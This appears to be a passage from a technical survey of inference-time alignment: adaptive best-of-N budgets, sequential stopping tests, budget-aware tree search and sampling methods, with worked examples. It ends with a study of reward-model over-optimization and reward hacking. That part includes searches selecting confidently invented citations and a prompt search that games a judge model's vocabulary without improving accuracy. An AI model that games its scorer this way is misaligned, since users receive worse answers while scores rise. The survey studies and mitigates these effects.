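Best-of-60 did worse than an ordinary response in Russian and German, so the reward model apparently ranked whole translations poorly in those languages. TMPC improved translations in English, Russian and German, partly by restoring missing text. In English, the share of sentences with no counterpart in the other language fell from 10.5% to zero. Comparing the translation sentence by sentence makes such omissions easy to find.

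On 500 short programming problems, TMPC solved 61% and TPO 48%. TMPC guided its search with results from the same tests that determined whether a program was correct. The 61% therefore measures how well TMPC can find programs that pass known tests, which is easier than writing a program that passes unseen ones.

In an experiment on long answers, Wang and colleagues replaced the oldest stored segments instead of the worst ones, and the reward dropped sharply. Changing the size of the segments or the store made little difference. More rounds didn't always help, since English translations improved for three rounds and then became slightly worse.

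The best step length seems to depend on how much text the scorer needs. Ding and colleagues got their best results on film reviews with steps of one token, probably because single words carry much of the tone. For summaries, steps of three to five tokens worked better. For math, *Adaptive Blockwise Search* doubled its blocks to 64 tokens because 32 often cut a reasoning step in half. Longer steps also reduce waiting, because the search pauses for scoring less often.

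## Deciding how many responses to sample

Best-of-N and PSST both sample the same number of responses for easy and hard prompts, which is too many for the easy ones and too few for the hard ones. An adaptive budget moves samples from easy prompts to hard ones.

*AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) gives an example with two prompts and 25 responses for each. A response to the first prompt is good with probability 0.95, and a response to the second with probability 0.05. Twenty-five responses almost certainly include a good one for the first prompt, but have only a 72% chance of including one for the second. The operator could instead draw 10 responses to each prompt and give the remaining 30 to the prompt that still has no good response. This is nearly always the second prompt, and its chance of success rises to 87% with the same total of 50 responses.

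The trial draws more responses to the first prompt than necessary. An operator who knew both probabilities in advance would draw only 2 responses to the first prompt and 48 to the second, raising the second prompt's chance to 91%. The benefit of adapting shrinks as the budget grows. With 50 responses per prompt, equal shares already give the second prompt a 92% chance, and a trial of 20 responses each raises this only to 98%.

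### A trial for every prompt

AdaBoN applies the same idea to graded rewards and a batch of prompts:

1. Draw a fixed number of responses to every prompt and score them.
2. Estimate each prompt's reward distribution. AdaBoN centres a small bell curve on each observed score and averages the curves, a technique known as kernel density estimation.
3. Simulate further draws from each estimated distribution to predict how much the best reward would rise with one more response, two more, and so on. The simulation makes no calls to the base model.
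4. Assign the remaining responses one at a time, each to the prompt with the largest predicted gain.
5. Generate all the assigned responses together and return the best response to each prompt.

Step 4 gives the best predicted total because the gain from each extra response never increases. A new response helps only by the amount it beats the best one so far, and that best can only improve.

If the rewards for a prompt are normally distributed, and the best response so far scores $z$ standard deviations above the mean, the expected gain from one more response is

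$$\sigma\big[\varphi(z) - z\,(1-\Phi(z))\big].$$

Suppose two prompts have the same reward distribution, but the best trial response scored two standard deviations above the mean for the first prompt and only one for the second. The expected gain from one more response is $0.008\sigma$ for the first prompt and about ten times as much, $0.083\sigma$, for the second. AdaBoN can therefore help even when all the prompts are equally hard, because it gives more responses to prompts whose best trial response happened to score low. Raman and colleagues also tested a simpler rule that divides the remaining responses according to the standard deviation of the rewards. This rule doesn't account for the best reward so far, and it did no better than dividing the responses equally.

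The main tests used twelve combinations of base model and reward model, with batches of five prompts and an average of 120 responses per prompt. The trial alone took 90 responses per prompt, which left 150 of the batch's 600 to assign. Raman and colleagues measured how often AdaBoN's best rewards added up to more than those from equal shares, where 50% would mean no difference. On prompts from AlpacaEval, the median across 50 batches was between 54% and 62%, depending on the models. AdaBoN also roughly matched equal shares when equal shares had 20% more responses, and it did better with larger batches.

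The gain is smaller when most responses score near the top of the range, because extra samples then add little for any prompt. ArmoRM's rewards for responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct followed this pattern, and this pair had a median of 49% on a set of safety prompts. The tests also compared only rewards, and no outside judge checked whether the higher-scoring responses were better.

AdaBoN adds up rewards from different prompts. Their scores have no common zero, but only gains affect the allocation, and under the Bradley–Terry model a one-point gain means the same improvement in the odds of preference on every prompt. However, the sum gives a point gained on a trivial question the same weight as a point gained on an important one.

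### Predicting the gain from the highest scores

Kernel density estimation gives little information about rewards much higher than any in the trial, which are the rewards a larger search is meant to find. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) therefore assume that the upper tail of the reward distribution, above some threshold, has exactly the shape of a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Below the threshold, the reward distribution can have almost any shape.

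Under this assumption, a few high rewards are enough to predict the best reward from $N$ responses. The published algorithm calculates the mean and standard deviation of the top 10% of the sampled rewards. For a normal distribution, the top 10% has a mean of $\mu + 1.755\sigma$ and a standard deviation of $0.411\sigma$, so these measurements give estimates of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The predicted best reward is then $\mu + \sigma m_N$, as in the formula for best-of-N.

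Suppose the top tenth of the rewards sampled so far for one opening has a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 0.41. The estimates are then $\sigma \approx 1.0$ and $\mu \approx 3.25$, and the predicted best of 1,000 responses is about 6.5. For another opening, the top tenth has a lower mean of 4.8 but a higher standard deviation of 0.62, and the predicted best of 1,000 is about 7.0. The second opening is therefore the better choice for a large search.

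Scaling-Law Guided (SLG) search uses these predictions to decide which partial response deserves more samples:

1. Generate several openings of 100 tokens each.
2. Complete each opening many times and score the complete responses.
3. Predict the best reward that each opening would reach with the whole budget.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on completions of the opening with the highest prediction.
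5. Return the highest-scoring response from any opening.

With a budget of 1,000 responses, the experiments used 8 openings and 65 completions of each. The pruning methods described earlier use a reward model to score unfinished text, and those scores are often inaccurate. SLG evaluates an opening by the complete responses that follow from it, but it has to generate those responses first.

Li and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which openings differ in average quality and completions vary around their opening's average, with both differences following normal distributions. If the two sources of variation are equally large, SLG with a large enough budget $N$ does at least as well as best-of-$N^{1.125}$. For $N = 1{,}000$, that would be best-of-$N$ with about 2,400 responses.

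The evidence for the tail assumption is narrower, coming from eleven openings by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. For two of them, with 5,000 rewards each, a normal curve matched the top fifth of the rewards very closely. The search uses far fewer rewards. The top tenth of 65 rewards is six or seven, and with a budget of 100 responses the top tenth is only two, so the estimates of $\sigma$ must be very noisy.

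SLG earned higher total rewards than best-of-N on three sets of competition problems, with both a 1-billion- and a 7-billion-parameter model. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives the total for best-of-1,000 with the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 as 247.1 in one paragraph and 337.9 in the next. The paper also doesn't report how many problems SLG solved, although every problem has a known answer.

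Some of the improvement may come from an extra step before the search. When there are no more openings than completions per opening, as was the case at every published budget, SLG first completes a larger set of openings once each and keeps those with the highest rewards. This way of choosing openings is much simpler and needs no assumption about tails.

### Stopping when one answer has a majority

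AdaBoN and SLG both run a trial of fixed size before they decide anything. AdaBoN also needs several prompts at once, so it doesn't work for a user who sends only one. A *sequential test* checks after every response whether to stop, so it works for a single prompt and can end early.

*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (Singh and Chowdhury, 2026) presents e-RWSC, a test for deciding when to stop sampling. It applies to questions with a short final answer, such as a number. Responses count as agreeing if they reach the same answer, even if their reasoning differs. Sampling stops when there is strong evidence that the base model gives one answer more than half the time.

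Stopping as soon as one answer has more than half of the responses would be simpler, but two of the first three responses may agree by luck, and repeated checks make stopping on a chance majority more likely. Abraham Wald's sequential test, published in 1945, allows for repeated checks but assumes that the operator chose the answer to test in advance, whereas here the leading answer can change as responses arrive.

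The new test avoids this problem with imaginary bets. Picture a gambler who starts with one coin and bets, before each new response, that its answer will be 12. The odds are fair if the base model answers 12 exactly half the time. If it does so half the time or less, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, and the chance of ever turning one coin into 40 is at most 1 in 40. A fortune of 40 coins is therefore good evidence that 12 has a majority. The full procedure gives every answer its own gambler:

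1. Sample a response, score it and extract its final answer.
2. When an answer appears for the first time, give it an account with one coin.
3. Before each later response, set a stake for every account. The stake rises with the estimated probability of that answer and is zero if the estimate is one half or less.
4. Sample the response. The account for its answer grows, and every other account with a stake shrinks.
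5. Stop if the account for the $j$-th answer to appear reaches $j(j+1)/\alpha$ coins. Return the highest-scoring response with that answer.
6. If the budget runs out first, return a response with the leading answer, without a guarantee.

Here $\alpha$ is the largest acceptable chance of certifying an answer that lacks a majority. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the first answer to appear needs 40 coins and the second needs 120. The thresholds rise so that the chances of error across answers add up to at most $\alpha$, however many different answers appear.

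The reward model affects the stakes and the leading answer through *reward-weighted self-consistency* (RWSC), in which each response gets a vote and higher rewards give votes more weight. RWSC acts as a majority vote when the weights are nearly equal, and as best-of-N when the highest-scoring response outweighs all the others combined. A poor reward model leads to poor stakes, which delay the decision, but the limit on false certifications still holds.

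If an answer has probability $\theta$ and the gambler stakes the best amount each time, the logarithm of the fortune grows on average by

$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta \,\|\, \tfrac12) = \theta \ln(2\theta) + (1-\theta)\ln\big(2(1-\theta)\big)$$

per response. This is the KL divergence between the answer's true probability and an even chance. To leading order, the number of responses needed is therefore

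$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{d_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta \,\|\, \tfrac12)}.$$

The table gives this number for $\alpha = 0.05$. The last column uses the 40 coins that the first answer actually needs.

| Probability of the answer | Growth per response | Responses, leading order | Responses to reach 40 coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.193 | 16 | 19 |
| 0.7 | 0.082 | 36 | 45 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 149 | 183 |

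Actual counts tend to be even higher, because the test has to estimate $\theta$ while setting the stakes. If no answer has a probability above one half, the search usually continues until the budget runs out.

### How much the test saves

Singh and Chowdhury's main result comes from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They sampled up to 512 responses per problem from the base model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. With the new test, the model answered 78.0% of problems correctly using 196.1 responses on average. This was 8.2 points higher than the 69.8% it achieved with best-of-512, with 61.7% fewer responses.

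Almost all of the accuracy gain comes from grouping the answers. RWSC with a fixed 512 responses scored 77.8%, compared with 77.4% for a plain majority vote. Best-of-512 is a weak baseline, since best-of-32 did better. The next table separates the two effects.

| Maximum responses | Best-of-N accuracy | RWSC accuracy, always using the maximum | e-RWSC accuracy | e-RWSC average responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
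| 32 | 71.4% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 19.3 |
| 64 | 69.2% | 77.0% | 77.0% | 32.9 |
| 128 | 70.2% | 77.6% | 77.8% | 57.9 |
| 512 | 69.8% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 196.1 |

Early stopping used 40% to 62% fewer responses than RWSC with a fixed sample count, with no loss of accuracy. Raising the maximum from 128 to 512 responses more than tripled the average number sampled and produced one more correct answer across 500 problems.

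The test saves many responses on easy problems but has no way to stop early on hard ones. Sampling stopped after fewer than eight responses on about 225 of the 500 problems. On another 174, the test never certified an answer, and sampling continued to the maximum of 512 responses. These 174 problems accounted for about 91% of all responses in the experiment. An operator can reduce this sampling by lowering the maximum or using a less strict test. A version based on Wald's test has no guarantee but scored 76.4% with an average of 18 responses.

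Savings also depend on how consistent the base model is. With a maximum of 24 responses, the average was 13 for Qwen2.5-7B but more than 22 for Llama-3-8B, which gave more varied answers. Sampling one response at a time makes the user wait longer. A server could instead generate eight at once and process them in order, though a few would be unnecessary when the test stops partway through a batch.

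A certified answer is the base model's majority answer, which may be wrong. If the model makes the same arithmetic mistake 90% of the time, the test will certify the mistake after about ten responses. In the MATH500 experiment, 94.5% of certified answers were correct, so about 18 of the 326 were wrong.

### When answers can't be grouped

A more serious limitation for alignment is that many requests have no final answer to extract. Sixteen summaries of a lease will all use different wording, and two that give the same rent may give different deposits. An operator could have another model sort the summaries into groups, but the guarantee would then apply only to those groups, and the largest group might not contain the best summary.

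Reward-based stopping rules don't need groups. Pandora's Box, one of the methods that Singh and Chowdhury used for comparison, stops when the expected gain from another response is smaller than the penalty for sampling it. If rewards are normally distributed and the penalty is $0.05\sigma$ per response, the search stops at the first response that scores at least about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. About one response in ten scores that high, so the search samples around ten on average.

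This rule depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. If the cost stays the same but the reward model's scores vary only a tenth as much, the cost becomes $0.5\sigma$, and the search stops after about two responses. A similar effect seems to have occurred in the MATH500 tests with a maximum of 24 responses. Pandora's Box always stopped at its minimum of four responses with ArmoRM, but drew about 15 with another reward model at the same cost setting. An operator should therefore express the cost in standard deviations or set it separately for each reward model.

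### Spending a token budget in a tree search

A tree search has to divide its token budget between opening new branches and completing existing ones. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses the same selection rule throughout, so it may open new branches when too few tokens remain to complete them. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki, ICML 2026) presents Budget-Guided MCTS, which changes the rule as tokens run out.

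Let $\rho$ be the share of the token budget that remains, which falls from 1 to 0. At each fork, the search follows the branch with the highest value of

$$\tilde{Q}(s) + \rho\, c\, P(s)\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s_p)}{N(s)}}.$$

The second term is an exploration bonus like the one in UCT, except that $N$ counts the nodes below a point in the tree instead of visits. Multiplying by $\rho$ shrinks the bonus as the search uses up its budget. In the earlier UCT example, the search tried branch B although A had the higher average. With the bonus multiplied by $\rho$, the search would switch to A once less than about 61% of the budget remained.

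The first term, $\tilde{Q}(s)$, is the branch's average score plus a depth bonus that grows as tokens run out. With 20% of the budget left, a partial response gets 0.4 extra points if it is halfway to the usual depth of an answer, and 0.72 if it is nine-tenths of the way there. A third change makes the search less likely to add branches late. The value of adding a branch is the average score of the existing branches plus $\rho$ times the variance of those scores, so a wide spread in scores encourages new branches mainly at the beginning.

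Miyamoto and colleagues tested the method on the hardest problems in MATH500. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at three per-problem token budgets. Repeated sampling is best-of-N with as many responses as the budget allows.

| Base model | Method | 10,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Repeated sampling | 39.3 | 43.8 | 45.0 |
| | Ordinary tree search | 33.3 | 40.6 | 43.0 |
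| | Budget-Guided MCTS | 39.3 | 46.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Repeated sampling | 63.2 | 66.4 | 70.2 |
| | Ordinary tree search | 61.9 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| | Budget-Guided MCTS | 66.2 | 69.9 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Repeated sampling | 76.6 | 76.1 | 76.6 |
| | Ordinary tree search | 70.4 | 77.9 | 79.1 |
| | Budget-Guided MCTS | 78.4 | 80.1 | 80.9 |

Budget-Guided MCTS beat ordinary tree search in all nine comparisons, by 1 to 8 points. It beat repeated sampling by only about 2 points on average. Even this comparison favours tree search, because the budget counts only the tokens that the base model generates, not the computation used to score every intermediate step with a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

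The fading exploration bonus seems to matter more than the depth bonus. Without the depth bonus, Llama's average accuracy across the three budgets was slightly higher, at 44.8% compared with 43.4%, while Qwen2.5-7B's was about a point lower. The reward model may have limited all the tree searches because it scored most steps close to 0 or 1, which made the promising ones hard to rank.

The method also did better in a separate test on physics problems. But the search in that test scored partial solutions by completing them and checking the results against the known answer, which a user asking the question wouldn't have.

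Unlike e-RWSC, Budget-Guided MCTS doesn't stop early to save compute on easy questions. It also delays finishing, so it risks ending without an answer. This happened more often than with the other methods on a harder set of competition problems, although Budget-Guided MCTS was more accurate overall. An operator who always needs an answer could reserve enough tokens for one ordinary response.

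## What narrowing the search can lose

Every method so far uses a score to choose among prompts or responses, and the score is useful only if it reflects quality. *Over-optimization* occurs when a search raises the reward model's score but quality stays the same or falls.

### When quality stops following the score

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variances add, so the score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Best-of-16 raises the expected score by $1.77 \times 1.41 \approx 2.50$. Quality and error have equal variance, so on average each accounts for half of this increase. The returned response is about 1.25 better than average, and the other 1.25 is reward model error.

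The user gets half the improvement that the score indicates. With this kind of error, quality keeps rising no matter how many samples the operator draws, and reaches 1.66 with 64.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove when this holds more generally. They analyse a rule that accepts only responses scoring above a threshold, which resembles best-of-N with a large N. If the error is independent of quality and light-tailed (extreme values are very rare), raising the threshold keeps raising quality. If the error is instead heavy-tailed (extreme values are much more common), average quality eventually falls back to the base model's level, because the highest scores come almost entirely from huge errors, and responses with huge errors are no better than average.

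Kwa and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores for 16,000 responses were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. But they think error and quality are probably not independent in practice.

Quality can fall below the base model's level if the reward model's largest errors occur on bad responses. Suppose 1% of the base model's responses cite invented sources in a confident tone. Each has a quality of −2, but the reward model scores it 8. Ordinary responses almost never score that high, so best-of-N almost always returns a response with invented sources when the pool contains one.

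| $N$ | Chance that the pool contains such a response | Average score returned | Average quality returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.71 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 15% | 3.31 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 47% | 5.54 | −0.08 |
| 256 | 92% | 7.69 | −1.69 |

An operator who looked only at the scores would choose 256 samples, the worst option in the table.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) replaced human raters with a "gold-standard" reward model and used its labels to train other reward models, which then guided best-of-N and reinforcement learning. As the output moved away from the base model, the gold-standard model's score similarly rose and then fell. Larger base models gained less from the search but over-optimized by about as much.

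An inaccurate reward model doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a model that adds the same constant to every response's true score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks responses perfectly, so selecting by score does no harm.

### Efficient search reaches the problem sooner

Pruning and selective branching save tokens but don't correct the reward model's errors. Suppose a pruning method finds the same winner as best-of-$N$ with a quarter of the compute. In the example above, an operator who keeps $N$ at 16 still gets an average quality of 0.77. If the operator instead uses the savings to search 64 responses, average quality falls to −0.08.

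This is a practical concern for methods such as Speculative Rejection. A search that achieves the reward of best-of-1,920 on a single processor can exploit many of the same errors in the reward model, even if it generates far fewer tokens. Operators who adopt an efficient method should therefore reconsider the size of the search, because a harmfully large search that once required too much compute may now be feasible.

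### How far best-of-N can move from the base model

One way to measure the strength of a search is the KL divergence between its output and the base model's ordinary responses. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that for best-of-N it satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{(N)} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

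where $\pi^{(N)}$ is the distribution of the returned response and the logarithm is natural. The bound is 0.64 for $N = 4$, 1.84 for $N = 16$ and 5.91 for $N = 1{,}000$.

The formula comes from ranking responses by score. Let $u$ be the share of the base model's responses that score lower than a given one. If no two responses tie and each is individually improbable, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for an ordinary sample. The largest of $N$ such values has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so the divergence is

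$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Earlier papers treated this expression as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues show that it can be far too high when the base model often gives the same responses. If only two responses are possible and they are equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit.

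The bound also extends to a blockwise version of best-of-N, which chooses the best continuation one block at a time. The blockwise version generally reaches tradeoffs between reward and divergence similar to those of ordinary best-of-N, with an $N$ ten times smaller. An operator who knows the number of candidates but not the selection method can therefore infer little about how strongly a search selects.

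Limiting divergence from the base model doesn't limit how much harm the search can do. In the invented-citation example, best-of-64 diverges from the base model by at most 3.17, yet its average quality is slightly lower than the base model's. A small divergence is enough to lower quality if it leads to a mistake that the reward model often makes.

The bound also doesn't cover a search that first changes the prompt. It compares best-of-N with the distribution that supplied the samples, which after a rewrite is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x')$, not $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. If $q$ is the distribution of the returned response, its divergence from the base model's answers to the original prompt is

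$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x')\big) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

The bound applies only to the divergence on the left. The expectation on the right depends on the rewrite and has no general limit. For example, if a rewrite raises the probability of one response from 0.001 to 0.9, the output distribution moves by at least 5.89 before the search selects anything. This is almost as far as the bound allows best-of-1,000 to move it.

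Limiting the length of the prompt doesn't solve this, because a one-line instruction can change a model's behaviour substantially, as Wahi points out. In his earlier work, an automatic search revised a prompt for finding defects, and the share of explanations that a judge model approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt led the model to use the judge's preferred vocabulary, but its precision in identifying defects did not change.

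If the original answers were poor, a good rewrite should move far from them. But a rewrite may also diverge because it changes the user's request, and the divergence doesn't show which happened.

### Coverage and the right number of samples

The best number of samples depends on the base model as well as the reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, describe the base model's contribution as *coverage*, or how much probability it gives to good responses. For a distribution $\pi_{\text{good}}$ that produces high-quality responses, they define

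$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{good}}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{good}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

A large $C$ means poor coverage. If $\pi_{\text{good}}$ is the base model restricted to its good responses, and these have total probability $p$, then $C = 1/p$, so a base model that writes a good response once in a hundred attempts has $C = 100$.

Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's ordinary responses. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, and with rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues show that the quality of best-of-N falls short of $\pi_{\text{good}}$ by at most about

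$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

The $C/N$ term shrinks because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good response. The $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$ term grows because best-of-N can make any response up to $N$ times as likely as before, including those that the reward model overrates. The reward model's mean squared error on the returned response can therefore be as high as $N\varepsilon^2$.

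With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the sum is 1.10 at 100 samples, 0.41 at about 740 and 1.01 at 10,000. These figures describe a worst case and don't predict the result for a particular prompt. But they show why a weak base model needs more samples while a weak reward model limits how many are useful, so an operator with both problems may have no good choice of $N$.

The same paper proposes an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which separates the size of the pool from the strength of the selection:

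1. Sample $N$ responses and score them.
2. Give each response the weight $\max\{0, (r-\lambda)/\beta\}$, with $\lambda$ chosen so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through the responses in order and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first one accepted.
4. If the search accepts none, return one more ordinary sample.

Weights that grow linearly with the score give extreme scores much less influence than exponential weights do. Suppose a pool of 64 from the earlier example contains one invented citation with a score of 8. Best-of-64 returns it every time, soft best-of-N with $\beta = 1$ about 95% of the time, and linear weights with $\beta = 1$ about 13% of the time. But when the pool contains no invented citation, linear weights give an average quality of only 0.70, compared with 1.66 for best-of-64.

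Huang and colleagues tested both methods on grade-school math problems (GSM8K) with the small model Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 responses per problem. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with ordinary sampling.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
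| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the OASST reward model, the accuracy of best-of-N rose at first and then fell as $N$ grew. With the two largest reward models, accuracy was still far above that of ordinary sampling at 8,192 samples. The choice of reward model mattered much more here than the selection rule.

The pessimistic method had a higher average than best-of-N in 8 of 12 comparisons across three sets of problems and all four reward models, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The setup also favoured the pessimistic method, because the researchers chose its best $\beta$ for each case but fixed $N$ for best-of-N. They suspect that the difference would be larger on tasks graded more finely than right or wrong.

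### Sampling from the aligned distribution

Instead of looking for the highest reward, a method can draw samples from $\pi^*$, the distribution that balances reward against closeness to the base model. *Sample, Don't Search* does this with an algorithm called QAlign, which repeatedly revises one response:

1. Generate a response $y$ to the prompt.
2. Pick a position in $y$ at random, keep everything before it, and have the base model write a new ending. This produces $y'$.
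3. Replace $y$ with $y'$ with probability
$$\min\left\{1,\ \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y')-r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right\},$$
where $|y|$ is the length of the response. Otherwise keep $y$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, recording the current response after each step.
5. Return the most common final answer. If the responses have no final answer to compare, return the one most similar to the others.

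If $\beta = 1$ and the new response is as long as the current one but scores 0.5 lower, QAlign accepts it 61% of the time. Accepting some lower-scoring responses keeps the chain from settling on the first response with an inflated score. Over many steps, the recorded responses follow $\pi^*$, a standard result for Metropolis–Hastings sampling. QAlign doesn't need token probabilities, so it can work with a closed model that lets the operator supply the beginning of a response.

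Increasing $N$ uses more compute and also makes best-of-N rely more on the reward model. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, best-of-16 reaches the same average reward as $\pi^*$ with $\beta \approx 0.57$, and best-of-1,000 the same as with $\beta \approx 0.31$. With QAlign, the operator fixes $\beta$ in advance, and extra steps only bring the samples closer to $\pi^*$ for that $\beta$. If the reward model is badly wrong, that distribution will favour bad responses too.

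The first experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model trained for math. On GSM8K, best-of-N did better than QAlign at first, but its error rate eventually rose while QAlign's kept falling. On a version of the test with altered numbers and irrelevant clauses, the reward model was less reliable, and a plain majority vote beat best-of-N. QAlign matched the majority vote only after a lot of computation.

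A second experiment used Tülu 3, an open family of models, with a general reward model and 1,024 responses per question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers or, for IFEval, the percentage of instructions followed.

| Test | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Vote weighted by reward | QAlign | Majority vote after DPO training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
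| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

QAlign beat best-of-N by 13.6 points on average, partly because it combines many responses, while best-of-N picks one by its score. Majority voting without a reward model accounts for 8.8 of those points, which leaves 4.8 for QAlign's sampling method. QAlign also beat the DPO-trained model on average, though the DPO-trained model did slightly better on three of the five tests.

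QAlign rewrites half a response at each step on average, so it generates about half as many tokens as independent sampling for the same number of responses. For 1,024 responses of 500 tokens, that is about 256,000 tokens instead of 512,000. But the steps must run one after another. At 100 tokens per second, a single chain would take about 43 minutes, while 1,024 independent responses would take 5 seconds on hardware that could generate them all at once. QAlign is therefore a poor choice for chat, but it could suit work that runs overnight.

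### Smaller budgets, ensembles and softer selection

The simplest way to reduce the risk while still using best-of-N is to stop at a moderate $N$. In the invented-citation example, 16 samples gave nearly the best possible result, and most of the gain came from the first four.

The amount of preference data also limits how much search is useful. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* finds that the gain in true quality grows roughly in proportion to

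$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further search has nothing more to gain. Increasing $M$ from 3,000 to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only about a quarter. The rule fitted experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, but they don't show how well it would fit human judgments.

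An operator can also combine several reward models. If four models have independent errors, averaging their scores cuts the error variance to a quarter. In the original example without invented citations, the quality gain from best-of-16 would rise from 1.25 to 1.58. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), ensembles of small reward models improved best-of-N by about 30% with clean preference labels and 75% with noisy ones. They also avoided over-optimization, except when the method simply averaged the scores of models trained on noisy labels. But ensembles multiply the compute needed for scoring, and they don't help with a mistake that all the models make. For example, models trained on the same data may all overrate an invented citation that is stated confidently.

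Softer selection gives high-scoring candidates other than the top one a chance of being chosen. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents HedgeTune, a procedure for choosing how strongly a search should follow the score, and reports better results than standard best-of-N. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft best-of-N with 75 candidates on models that control robots and called it a modest mitigation. Very soft selection lost most of the benefit of searching, and no single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every kind of scoring error.

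*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unusual responses only. A second model learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and a candidate's score drops when the prediction is poor. On GSM8K, accuracy with this penalty kept improving as $N$ grew, while accuracy with standard best-of-N rose and then fell. But an excellent response may also be unusual, in which case the method would lower its score too.

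### Losing variety when a search commits early

A two-stage search can also fail even when the reward model scores complete responses perfectly, because if the coarse stage keeps only one prompt, every later response depends on that choice. Suppose a user asks how to end a lease but doesn't say whether they are the tenant or the landlord. If the search keeps only a prompt about tenants, it will compare many answers for tenants and none that help a landlord.

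Suppose the coarse stage ranks the right reading first 80% of the time and second the other 20%. Each response is good with probability 0.2 under the right reading and 0 under the wrong one. The table compares using only the top-ranked prompt with dividing the responses equally between the top two.

| Responses | Chance of a good response, top prompt only | Chance of a good response, top two prompts |
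|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47% | 36% |
| 8 | 67% | 59% |
| 16 | 78% | 83% |
| 32 | 80% | 97% |

Committing early works better with a small budget, but its success rate cannot exceed 80%. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found the same reversal in searches that score partial solutions. In one comparison, guided search was over 20% better than repeated sampling at one sample, but lost its advantage by 16 samples. In another, repeated sampling overtook guided search at 4 samples and led by about 20% at 32. The problem was worse on harder questions. A likely cause is that the scorer discards good partial solutions, which extra samples can't recover.

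That study didn't search over prompts, but HIA's heuristic also lost its advantage over random selection when it kept more prompts. An operator can limit the loss by keeping two prompts that interpret the request differently, or by generating some of the responses from the user's original wording. When the interpretations differ as much as tenant and landlord, asking the user is better than either method.

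### Checking with a judge outside the search

Detecting over-optimization requires a second measure of quality, because the scores of the reward model that guides the search can't be used to find that model's mistakes. The second measure can be human ratings, a separate judge model's scores or, where possible, a test of whether the answer is correct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the usual comparison, in which a growing gap between the guiding model's scores and a held-out model's scores indicates over-optimization.

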